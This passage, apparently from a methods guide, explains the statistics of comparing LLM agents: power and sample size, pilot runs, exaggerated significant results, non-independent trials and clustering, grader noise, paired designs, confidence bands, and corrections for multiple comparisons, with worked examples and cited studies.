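The entries of one and two runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' table are misleading. Their derivation assumes that the standard deviation is known, but a t-test has to estimate it from the runs being compared. One run gives no estimate, so Welch's test can't be calculated, however large the gap. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate between people, calls two repeats "a hard minimum" for this reason.

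A researcher who runs an agent only once can use a standard deviation estimated from other runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unmodified agent three times and used that spread to judge 15 modified versions that it ran only once. This assumes that the modifications don't change the noise. The paper checked the assumption by running nine other modified versions three times each. That check is weak for any single version, because with three runs on each side, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant.

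With two runs per agent, a t-test is possible but has little power. The table lists two runs as enough to detect a 5-point gain with at least 80% power when the standard deviation is 1.5. But Student's equal-variance test has only 2 degrees of freedom here, so the difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant, and the power is about 45%. A third run per agent would raise this to about 86%. Welch's test has even less power with two runs. In the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, Student's test detected a gap of two standard deviations 22% of the time with two runs per side, and Welch's test detected it 11% of the time.

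The formula is much more accurate for larger experiments. The table's 9 runs should be 10, and its 36 should be 37. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of models that rewrite the software around them, used both methods to calculate how many independent rewriting attempts are needed to detect a 3-point gain. The normal approximation gave 124, and the exact t-test calculation gave 126.

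A power calculation also has to match the planned experiment. An earlier version of *AgentFairBench* calculated power for one model call per case, although its test averaged two or three calls. Averaging reduces noise, so the corrected figures were roughly twice as favourable.

### Why a pilot of five trials is too small

The usual way to estimate σ is to run a pilot, a small preliminary experiment. If scores are bell-shaped, about 59% of five-trial pilots give a standard deviation below the true one. The squared standard deviation is still right on average, because a few large overestimates balance many moderate underestimates. The planning formula uses this square, so errors in the estimate have a large effect on n. About one in ten of these pilots gives an n that is roughly a quarter of the number of trials needed, or less.

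In 2018 Colas and colleagues worked through a case in which the true standard deviation was 1 and the gap to detect was 0.9. A one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one direction, needs 17 runs per algorithm for 80% power. A five-run pilot can easily give a standard deviation of 0.6, which is only about one standard deviation below the average estimate from pilots of that size. A plan based on that estimate would use seven runs per algorithm, which give about 48% power when the true standard deviation is 1.

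Their real data show how unstable such estimates are. The first of two learning algorithms looked noisier after five runs each, with a standard deviation of 1,341 against 990, but the second looked noisier after ten runs each, with 1,454 against 1,086.

Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula prescribes. The extra runs are needed because an estimate from even a 20-run pilot has a one in ten chance of being too low by about 40% or more. Small pilots are even less reliable when failures are rare. If an agent's business collapses in 10% of its trials, 59% of five-trial pilots will contain no collapse, and the developer will then greatly underestimate how much the results vary and plan too few trials.

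An evaluator without a usable pilot can express the gap in standard deviations, as the standardized effect δ/σ, where σ² is the average of the two variances. The shop's seven-point gap is 0.74 standard deviations. The table lists the power of Welch's test in Colas and colleagues' 2019 simulations of bell-shaped scores, alongside the number of trials a t-test needs when the variances are equal.

| Standardized effect | Power of Welch's test in the simulations | Trials per agent for 80% power |
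|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% with 50 trials, 94% with 100 | 64 |
| 1 | 55% with 10 trials, 86% with 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 77% with 5 trials, 99% with 10 | 6 |

Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 trials for the smallest effect, 20 for the middle one and 5 to 10 for the largest. Elsewhere in the same paper they give "more than 50" for the smallest effect and just over 10 for the largest. The figures differ because they simulated only a few sample sizes, and the exact answers fall between those sizes. The shape of the score distribution made little difference to the main entries. For two-peaked and skewed scores, power stayed within three percentage points of the bell-curve value, both with 50 trials at an effect of 0.5 and with 20 trials at an effect of 1.

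### The smallest difference an experiment can detect

The budget often fixes the number of trials. Solving the formula for δ then gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that the experiment would detect with the chosen power. For 80% power, it is about 2.8 standard errors. In the shop, it is about 13 points with ten trials per agent (after allowing for the t-distribution) and about 7 points with 30 trials.

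The software company Basedash calculated the minimum detectable difference for an internal test of its data-analysis agent after using the test for about a year. With three trials per scenario, the minimum was about 10 points, but most of the company's changes to the agent changed its score by 1 to 3 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 25 times as much data as detecting a 10-point difference.

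Even 52 runs can be too few to detect a small difference between agents. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight delay experiment, the typical standard deviation was 0.0107, so 52 runs per pairing could reliably detect gaps of about 0.006. The gap between pi and OpenCode was 0.0053, and detecting it reliably would take about 66 runs of each. Switching all three agents to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, and about 21 runs per side would be enough to detect that. Even so, when one run on each model was compared, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

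Power analysis can also find the largest standard deviation that a given number of runs can tolerate. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how much language models' reasoning scores vary, calculates this limit for detecting a 5-point difference with 90% power. With about five runs per system, the limit is about 2.1 points. The benchmark uses 30 runs, which raises the limit to nearly 6 points.

A gap smaller than the minimum detectable difference can still be significant, because it only has to exceed about 1.96 standard errors, or 70% of that minimum. When Basedash began comparing models scenario by scenario, a cheaper model scored 7.3 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 14.6. That interval implies a minimum detectable difference of about 10 points, so the test would have missed a true drop of 7.3 points about half the time.

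Calculating power after the experiment from the observed gap adds nothing to the p-value. Jarmak points out that the calculation treats a noisy result as if it were the target. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the true gap is.

### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

Low power hides real differences and exaggerates the ones that the test finds. Suppose the true gap in the shop is seven points and the developer runs ten trials per agent. The observed gap then usually has to exceed about nine points to be significant. It would average seven points over all experiments, but about 11 over only the significant ones. With 30 trials per agent, the cut-off is about five points and the significant results average about 7.8.

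Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power. Exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power, and below about 10% a significant result also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign. One of their examples is a study of nearly 3,000 people that found attractive parents 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from that study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

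Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that, for any unbiased, bell-shaped estimate with a known standard error, significant results exaggerate the true effect by a larger proportion as power falls. When power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals of significant results also contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For language-processing benchmarks, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found in simulations that significant results were more exaggerated, and more often had the wrong sign, when test sets were smaller or the models differed less.

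Jarmak compared two coding agent configurations on test tasks generated by a tool she had built, which draws on a code repository's past changes. In single runs, one configuration led the other by 0.054. When she ran each configuration three times on the same five tasks, the lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. In the first comparison, the leading configuration had scored 0.300 higher on one task, enough to add 0.060 to a five-task average. When the task was repeated, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The original lead came from one unusually low score for the other configuration.

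The first lead was never statistically significant, because single runs gave no estimate of the noise. But people also select results without testing significance, for example by following up the most striking number on a leaderboard. Any such selection favours results in which luck adds to the true effect. The repeated experiment was precise enough to detect a lead of about 0.005 on those five tasks, so it would almost certainly have found a real lead of 0.054.

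Exaggerated results also lead to follow-up experiments with too few trials. If the shop developer used an 11-point lead from a significant ten-trial experiment as δ, the formula would give about 13 trials per agent for the next experiment. If the true gap were seven points, that experiment would have about 43% power. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise against taking δ from a small earlier study. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend using the smallest difference that would change a decision, which has to be chosen on grounds other than earlier results.

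### The shop with 30 trials per agent

Suppose the developer follows the original plan, runs 30 new trials of each agent, and gets the same means and standard deviations as before. The standard error of the gap is √(36/30 + 144/30) = 2.45, so t = 7/2.45 = 2.86. With 42.6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.007, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 2.1 to 11.9 points.

| Trials per agent | Standard error of the gap | t | P-value |
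|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.24 | 1.65 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 3.35 | 2.09 | 0.049 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 2.86 | 0.007 |

The agents and the seven-point gap between them are the same in every row, and only the number of trials differs. With these means and standard deviations, the result becomes significant at 16 trials per agent. In a real experiment, the means would change as trials came in. A developer should fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until p falls below 0.05 would produce far more than 5% false positives.

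The best estimate of A's lead may still be less than seven points. If the developer knows how large the true differences between her agents usually are, she can correct for exaggeration by moving the estimate towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator's version assumes that true differences follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and multiplies the observed gap by τ²/(τ² + standard error²). If τ is 4 points, the seven-point lead shrinks to 3.3 points with ten trials per agent and to 5.1 with 30. The correction depends on an accurate value of τ, which she would have to estimate from earlier comparisons, including those that found no significant difference.

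## Which trials count as independent observations

The shop developer's p-value of 0.007, calculated from 30 trials per agent, assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose she had written only six scenarios for each agent and run each one five times. If one scenario, in which a customer returns a broken lamp without a receipt, is unusually hard, all five of its trials will tend to score low. After the first of these trials, the other four provide less information about the agent's average across all possible scenarios than four trials of new scenarios would.

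The right n is the number of independent units. An independent unit is the smallest part of an experiment that shares no task, history or setting with the other parts. In this version of the shop experiment the unit is the scenario, so n is six per agent. Statisticians call counting related measurements as if they were independent "pseudoreplication". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a computer network and records the delays of a million packets. Using n = 1,000,000 gives a tiny standard error, but all the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, so the student has only one independent unit. Krishnamachari recommends running the simulation with 30 seeds, calculating the mean delay for each, and analysing those 30 means.

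### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in single-trial scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between reruns of the same task. At ρ = 0 all tasks are equally hard, and a repeat is as informative as a new task. At ρ = 1 every trial of a task gets the same score, so repeats add nothing.

Suppose single-trial scores have variance σ², and an agent attempts one task m times. Averaging the m scores reduces the rerun noise but not the effect of the task's difficulty, so the variance of the average is

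$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For m independent trials, the variance of the mean would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in models' answers, credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

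An experiment with 20 scenarios, 50 trials of each, and ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so its 1,000 trials are worth about 64 independent ones. A developer who uses n = 1,000 will report a standard error about four times too small. Five trials of each scenario would already be worth about 45 independent trials. Running more than 50 of each would hardly help, because trials of the same 20 scenarios can never be worth more than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent ones.

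With the same correlation, 30 shop trials from six scenarios have a design effect of 2.2, so they give about as much information as 14 independent trials. The standard error of the gap between the agents rises from 2.45 to about 3.6 points. A t-test on the six scenario averages per agent would give a p-value of about 0.09 instead of 0.007.

### More repeats or more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu apply the same variance formula as Miller to pass rates, with N trials of each of M tasks:

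$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{N}\right)$$

Here p is a task's true pass rate and τ² is the variance of p across tasks. N divides only the second term, while M divides both.

One simulation drew true pass rates for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1 and ran 20 trials of each task. The average pass rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points as an estimate for new tasks. Treating the 400 trials as independent gives 2.5 points, which is too low. It is also slightly too high for estimating how the agent would score on the same 20 tasks again. The standard error for that estimate is 2.0 points, because the differences between tasks no longer matter.

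Suppose an agent passes 35% of a 500-task benchmark in one run. The standard error for new tasks of the same kind is √(0.35 × 0.65/500), or about 2.1 points, which includes the noise between runs on the same tasks. If that noise is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents, the remaining variance is 2.13² − 1.5² ≈ 2.3, so about 1.5 points of error would remain even after unlimited reruns. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error to 1.6 points, but treating their 5,000 results as independent trials would give 0.7. In this example, one run on 1,000 tasks would be about as precise as unlimited reruns on 500.

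The correlation in real agent benchmarks is often well above 0.3. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, both with web search. On GAIA's two easier levels, it was between 0.56 and 0.77. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups.

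GPT-5 passed 44% of its 1,664 trials on the hardest GAIA questions, but the 95% interval ran from 28% to 60% because there were only 26 questions. The paper also prints a formula that divides by the total number of trials. Using that formula would have narrowed the interval to about 42% to 47%.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a reliable evaluation, because it means the agent behaves consistently on each question. A high correlation also means that repeated trials add little information. Their method tends to overestimate the correlation when there are few trials per question, because each question's average still contains noise from run to run. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64.

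Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of trials, the standard error is smallest with as many tasks as possible and few trials of each. With 400 trials, attempting 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than attempting ten tasks 40 times each. Their example assumes a correlation of 0.83 between trials of the same task, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% at a correlation of 0.5.

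Repeating tasks makes more sense when a benchmark has no more tasks to add, or when writing a task costs far more than running one. In Miller's example, where pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each question twice instead of once lowers the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times lowers the variance by half.

### When tasks come in groups

Tasks can also be related to each other. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a developer might write ten shop scenarios around the same late supplier. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this without a separate estimate of ρ. For n questions, with $s_{i,c}$ the score on question i in cluster c and $\bar{s}$ the overall average, the formula is

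$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares each sum. If questions in a cluster tend to score above or below average together, these sums are large and so is the standard error. If the questions are unrelated, many deviations cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

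Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

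Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. The formula measures deviations from the observed average, which is calculated from the same clusters, so the deviations are smaller than they would be around the true average. Didenko and colleagues cite a guide by the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

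With six clusters of equal size, the usual cut-off of 1.96 would give about 13% false positives, even if the cluster averages follow a bell curve. A simple remedy is to average the scores within each cluster and run a t-test on the averages. The t-distribution accounts for the small number of averages, but the test will detect only large differences.

### Separating the grader's noise from the agent's

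The regradings in *MM-ToolSandBox* can also separate the judge's noise from the agent's. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points over three full reruns and 0.95 over three regradings of the same transcripts. The variances of independent sources add, so the agent's standard deviation is √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points. On these figures, the judge caused about 60% of the variance.

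If so, grading every transcript three times and averaging would lower the standard deviation from 1.21 to about 0.93 without any new trials. But three repeats give very rough estimates. For the agent whose regradings varied more than its full reruns, subtracting the regrading variance from the rerun variance would give a negative variance.

Repeated grading also can't remove a bias that affects all of a judge's grades. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 transcripts. By majority vote they passed 44, while the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34. The gap between two agents may stay the same if the judge is equally strict with both, but judges aren't always equally strict. With Claude as the judge, GPT-5.4 beat the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 by 41.5% to 34.9%. When a larger Qwen model graded the same transcripts, the scores were 47.2% and 47.3%. On average, the Qwen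 judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a judge from Google's Gemini family did, and other agents 1.3 points higher. All trials graded by one judge share its bias, so a standard error calculated from them doesn't include it.

### Populations of agents that interact

Some simulations contain many agents that affect one another, such as traders in a market or users of a social network. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested what happens when copies of one model talk. They built populations of eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same prompt and settings. Half of each population received one private brief about how to divide a budget, and the other half received a different brief. In eight populations, the agents talked in pairs within their own half for 30 rounds. In the other five populations, the agents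 never talked.

Before and after the budget task, every agent answered an unrelated ten-question personality questionnaire. It scores five traits from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured drift as the total change across the five. When the budget was for community grants, drift averaged 1.68 in the populations that talked and 0.76 in those that didn't. In a second scenario, about a company's spending on automation and training, the averages were 1.63 and 0.71. In both scenarios, the difference between the populations that talked and those that didn't is about 0.18 points per trait.

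For their main p-values, Zheng and colleagues reduced each population to one average and used an exact permutation test, which recalculates the difference between groups for every possible relabelling of the populations. Five of the 13 populations were silent, so there are 1,287 possible labellings. In the community grant scenario, only the real labelling gave a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the second scenario, five labellings did, so the p-value is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

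With fewer populations, such a test can't give a small p-value, however large the effect. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the software that extracted structured memories from the conversations and compared two groups of three populations. The populations in one group talked, while those in the other had neither briefs nor conversations. As with the Mann–Whitney test on three trials per agent, there are only 20 possible labellings. Swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/20, or 0.10. With four populations per group, there are 70 labellings and the minimum falls to about 0.03.

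In the community grant scenario of that follow-up, every population that talked drifted more than every population that didn't, and the exact p-value was 0.10. Welch's test gave 0.00000006 on the 48 individual agents, and it gives between 0.03 and 0.04 on the six population averages. The latter can be below 0.10 because Welch's test assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, and three values per group are too few to check that.

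The experiment doesn't show that conversation caused all of the drift. Agents that wrote the same number of messages privately, with no partner, drifted by 1.45 and 1.43 in the two scenarios, which accounts for about three quarters of the effect. The difference between private writing and conversation was not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Another limitation is that the questionnaire was designed for people. The effect also varied between models. In tests with eight talking and five silent populations per scenario, two of five other models drifted significantly more after talking than after silence in both scenarios, while GPT-4.1-mini showed little difference.

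Drift also doesn't imply dependence, because agents can all change a lot without members of the same population changing in similar ways. The intraclass correlation of drift within populations was −0.08 and 0.03 where agents talked to each other, and the highest value, 0.13, came from populations where they never talked. These correlations therefore give little support to the title's claim that interaction "breaks replicate independence".

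Treating each population as one observation is still the right choice. The researchers assigned conversation or silence to whole populations, and Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others showing that a study's sampling and treatment assignment determine the clusters, rather than the size of the measured correlation alone. A correlation estimated from eight populations is also imprecise, and other outcomes may be more closely related. For example, the agents worded their stated beliefs more similarly within each half of a population as the rounds went on. When one agent keeps notes from trial to trial, its trials also share a history, so the whole sequence is one unit.

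### Giving both agents the same tasks

Dependence between the two agents' scores can make a comparison more precise. If A and B attempt the same scenarios, a hard scenario lowers both scores, and much of its difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. If the scores have correlation r across scenarios, the variance of the difference is

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

Suppose the developer runs each agent once on the same 30 scenarios and gets the means and standard deviations from the shop example. A paired t-test calculates the difference between the agents' scores in each scenario and divides the average difference by its standard error. With standard deviations of 6 and 12, the variance of the differences is 36 + 144 − 144r, where r is the correlation between the two agents' scores across scenarios.

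| Correlation between A's and B's scores | Standard error of the gap | t | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 2.86 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 | 3.28 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 3.69 | 0.0009 |
| 0.8 | 1.47 | 4.76 | 0.00005 |

Welch's test leaves out the correlation term, so its standard error stays at 2.45 points whatever the correlation is. At a correlation of 0.5, its false positive rate would be about 1% instead of 5%, and it would miss more real differences. To detect a seven-point gap with 80% power, the paired test needs about 20 scenarios, while a plan based on Welch's test would use about 30.

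Rerun noise limits the correlation between two agents' scores. Even if scenario difficulty is perfectly correlated across the agents, the noise in their single trials is unrelated. If ρ is 0.5 for each agent, the correlation between their single-trial scores can't exceed 0.5. Averaging several trials per scenario before subtracting one agent's scores from the other's raises that limit.

Repeats can therefore be more useful in a paired comparison than in estimating one agent's score. In a paired comparison, the variance that repeats can't reduce comes from how much the gap between the agents varies across tasks, not from how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If agent A were truly seven points better on every task, repeating a task would be as informative as adding a new one.

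Miller calculates that, with 198 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' true pass rates, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But Miller makes an arithmetic error, writing that a correlation of 0.5 removes a third of the variance between questions when the paper's formula gives half. The correct values are about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

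The standard error of a paired gap also depends on whether the claim covers new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a version trained further on business tasks. On 98 retail tasks, the trained version's pass rate was 3.9 points higher, with a standard error of 0.8. Rerun noise alone would produce about that much error with 20 trials per task, so the figure fits a claim about those 98 tasks. For new retail tasks, the standard error should also reflect how much the gain varies from task to task. The pass rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split as uneven as 45 to 16 would occur with a probability of about 0.0003. The improvement probably extends to similar tasks, but its average size is less certain than the standard error of 0.8 suggests.

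For single pass-or-fail trials on the same tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the agents' results differ. Suppose agent A passes 26 of 30 tasks and agent B passes 19. A passes eight tasks that B fails, and B passes one that A fails. If the agents were equally good, each of these nine tasks would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would have a probability of 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.07.

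The order of the trials matters too. If all of A's trials run in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, a busy server could slow down only one of the agents. Krishnamachari recommends running both systems under each set of conditions, in random order, and analysing the differences.

### How far agents can share a random seed

Simulation researchers often give both systems the same random events, a technique called common random numbers. Krishnamachari's main example compares two rules for choosing which computing job to run next. With a shared seed, both rules schedule the same jobs arriving at the same times, so a lucky run of short jobs can't favour only one of them.

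The shop developer can match only part of a trial between two LLM agents. She can fix the customers, their requests and the supplier's delays before the trial starts, and give both agents the same list. She should generate the whole list in advance, because if the simulator draws random numbers as it runs, one extra action by agent A could use up a number and change every later event.

The evaluator has less control over a simulated customer played by an LLM. The customer can start with the same private script in both trials, but its replies depend on what the agent writes, so the conversations soon differ.

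A shared seed for the agents' own token sampling has even less effect. Two agents assign different probabilities to the next token, so the same random number can lead to a good choice for one and a bad choice for the other. Even one model given two slightly different prompts soon produces different text, and from then on the same random numbers apply to different choices.

On many hosted services, a developer can't make an agent repeat a run exactly. Didenko and colleagues recount a test in which Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. With software that makes the calculation independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Settings that enforce repeatability slow a server by about a third, and hosted services don't guarantee repeatability.

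The paired test doesn't require identical random events. The developer can calculate the correlation between A's and B's scores to see how much the shared conditions helped. If the correlation is zero, pairing only raises the cut-off for t slightly, from 2.02 to 2.05 with 30 scenarios.

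## What confidence bands show, and the cost of making many comparisons

Papers often present comparisons between agents as plots, with a bar or shaded band around each mean. The band can show several different things. For agent B in the shop, with a mean of 55, a standard deviation of 12 and bell-shaped scores, the four common choices are:

| Band | With 20 trials | With 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
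| Lowest to highest trial (typical) | 33 to 77 | 26 to 84 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 43 to 67 | 43 to 67 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 49.4 to 60.6 | 52.3 to 57.7 |
| Mean ± standard error | 52.3 to 57.7 | 53.7 to 56.3 |

The range and the standard deviation describe how much individual trials vary, while the confidence interval and the standard error describe uncertainty about the mean. The range tends to widen with more trials, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme score. A reader who mistakes B's standard-error band for the spread of its trials would expect most trials to score between 52 and 58, but only about 18% of trials would.

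A standard-error band is also weak evidence about the mean. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it contains the true mean in about 68% of large experiments but in only 58% of experiments with three trials. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, often without a label, and that readers assume these bands almost certainly contain the true value.

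Significance labels can also be confusing. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of an agent that searches scientific literature, presents more than 300 scores as "mean ± standard deviation across five independent evaluation runs (p < 0.05)". A p-value belongs to a comparison, and the caption doesn't specify one. Welch's test on the printed figures shows that the final agent scores significantly higher than it did before reinforcement learning on one of the paper's two new benchmarks (p ≈ 0.02) but not on the other (p ≈ 0.34).

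### Overlapping intervals don't show equality

With 20 trials per agent, the 95% interval for the mean is 59.2 to 64.8 for A and 49.4 to 60.6 for B. The difference between the means is significant at the 5% level even though these intervals overlap. The gap is 7 points with a standard error of 3 points, so t = 7/3 = 2.33, and Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

The two intervals overlap whenever the gap between the means is smaller than the sum of their half-widths, 2.8 + 5.6 = 8.4 points. The threshold for significance is lower because independent errors rarely both reach their half-widths in opposite directions. It is about √(2.8² + 5.6²) = 6.3 points, or 6.1 with the degrees of freedom from Welch's formula. The seven-point gap is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. When two intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo points out.

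If two 95% intervals for the mean don't overlap, and the agents have equal numbers of trials, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. This also holds for paired trials, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two standard errors. It doesn't hold for standard-error bands, since two bands of equal width that just touch give a p-value of about 0.16. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a rule of thumb for independent groups with at least ten measurements each and similar standard errors, which is that the means must be about three standard errors apart for the difference to be significant.

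Nearly separate bands can also arise by chance, as they did when Colas and colleagues compared two sets of runs of the same code.

Plotting the difference itself avoids the overlap problem, and *Confidence intervals for two sample means* suggests doing this when only the difference matters. For the shop, the plot would show a lead of 7 points with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 13.1.

### Bands along a curve

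Many simulations produce a curve for each agent, such as its bank balance on each simulated day. The usual 95% confidence band is pointwise, so at any one time step it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A simultaneous band would contain the whole true curve in 95% of experiments, so it must be wider.

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a classic model of segregation. Simulated residents from two groups live on a grid, and each one moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. In the new version, one resident asks an LLM to classify its neighbours. The researchers ran the original and new versions 20 times each and used t-tests to compare the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps. They found no difference and concluded that the LLM hadn't changed the model's behaviour.

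If the two versions were identical, 60 tests at the 5% level would give 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives on average, so a few significant steps would have been weak evidence of a difference. Finding none is also weak evidence that the versions behave alike, because the confidence intervals could be up to 10 percentage points wide, while one resident out of roughly 320 directly changes the share by only 0.3 points. Showing that the versions behave alike requires a different kind of test.

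*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same average number of false positives for 60 independent tests. The average holds even if the tests are correlated, but correlation changes the chance of at least one false positive. That chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, if the 60 steps are independent, 46% if they move together in 12 independent blocks of five, and 5% if they all always move together. In the last case, every step is significant whenever one is. Steps in a simulation are usually correlated because each state develops from the one before, so 20 significant steps in a row may be little more evidence than one.

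A simple way to build a simultaneous band is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of steps. With 20 trials and 60 steps, this makes each interval about 1.9 times as wide, which is wider than necessary if the steps are correlated. To get a narrower band, a developer can resample whole trials, record the largest deviation anywhere on the curve in each resample (measured in standard errors), and use the 95th percentile of those deviations to set the width. With few trials, this band is too narrow, as with other bootstrap methods. A developer who only cares about the final balance can avoid the problem of multiple comparisons by deciding in advance to test only the last day.

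The same issue arises when results are not plotted over time. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 12 combinations of a model and a scaffold played ten board games. The paper gives a 95% interval for each of the 120 results and states that these are "not simultaneous bounds across cells". Even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, on average six of the 120 would miss the true value.

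### Correcting a set of p-values

Suppose the shop developer compares A and B on five outcomes, with 30 trials per agent. If the agents were equally good on all five and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The table lists her p-values from smallest to largest, with the cut-offs from three corrections.

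| Outcome | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Refunds | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Stock errors | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Late deliveries | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Politeness | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four of the outcomes are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which is five, so an outcome is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.01. Only the overall score meets that threshold. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 5 × 0.01, so it is at most 5% however the tests are correlated.

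Holm's method works through the p-values from smallest to largest, comparing each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still remaining. The overall score passes at 0.05/5 and refunds at 0.05/4. Stock errors fail at 0.05/3, so the procedure stops and counts them and the remaining outcomes as non-significant. Suppose the agents are truly equal on three of the five outcomes. When the procedure reaches the first of those three, at most two others have passed, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that small, which would be a false positive, is at most 5%. Bonferroni gives the same guarantee, but Holm's method always finds at least as many significant results.

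The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a cut-off for each by multiplying 0.05 by its rank and dividing by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its cut-off is counted as significant, along with all smaller ones. Three outcomes are significant by this method: overall score, refunds and stock errors. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

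A 5% false discovery rate is an average over repeated experiments. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) interprets it as a limit on the expected number of false positives in a given set of significant results, which is too strong. If the agents were equal on every outcome, the method would still give a significant result in up to 5% of experiments, and every significant result in those experiments would be false.

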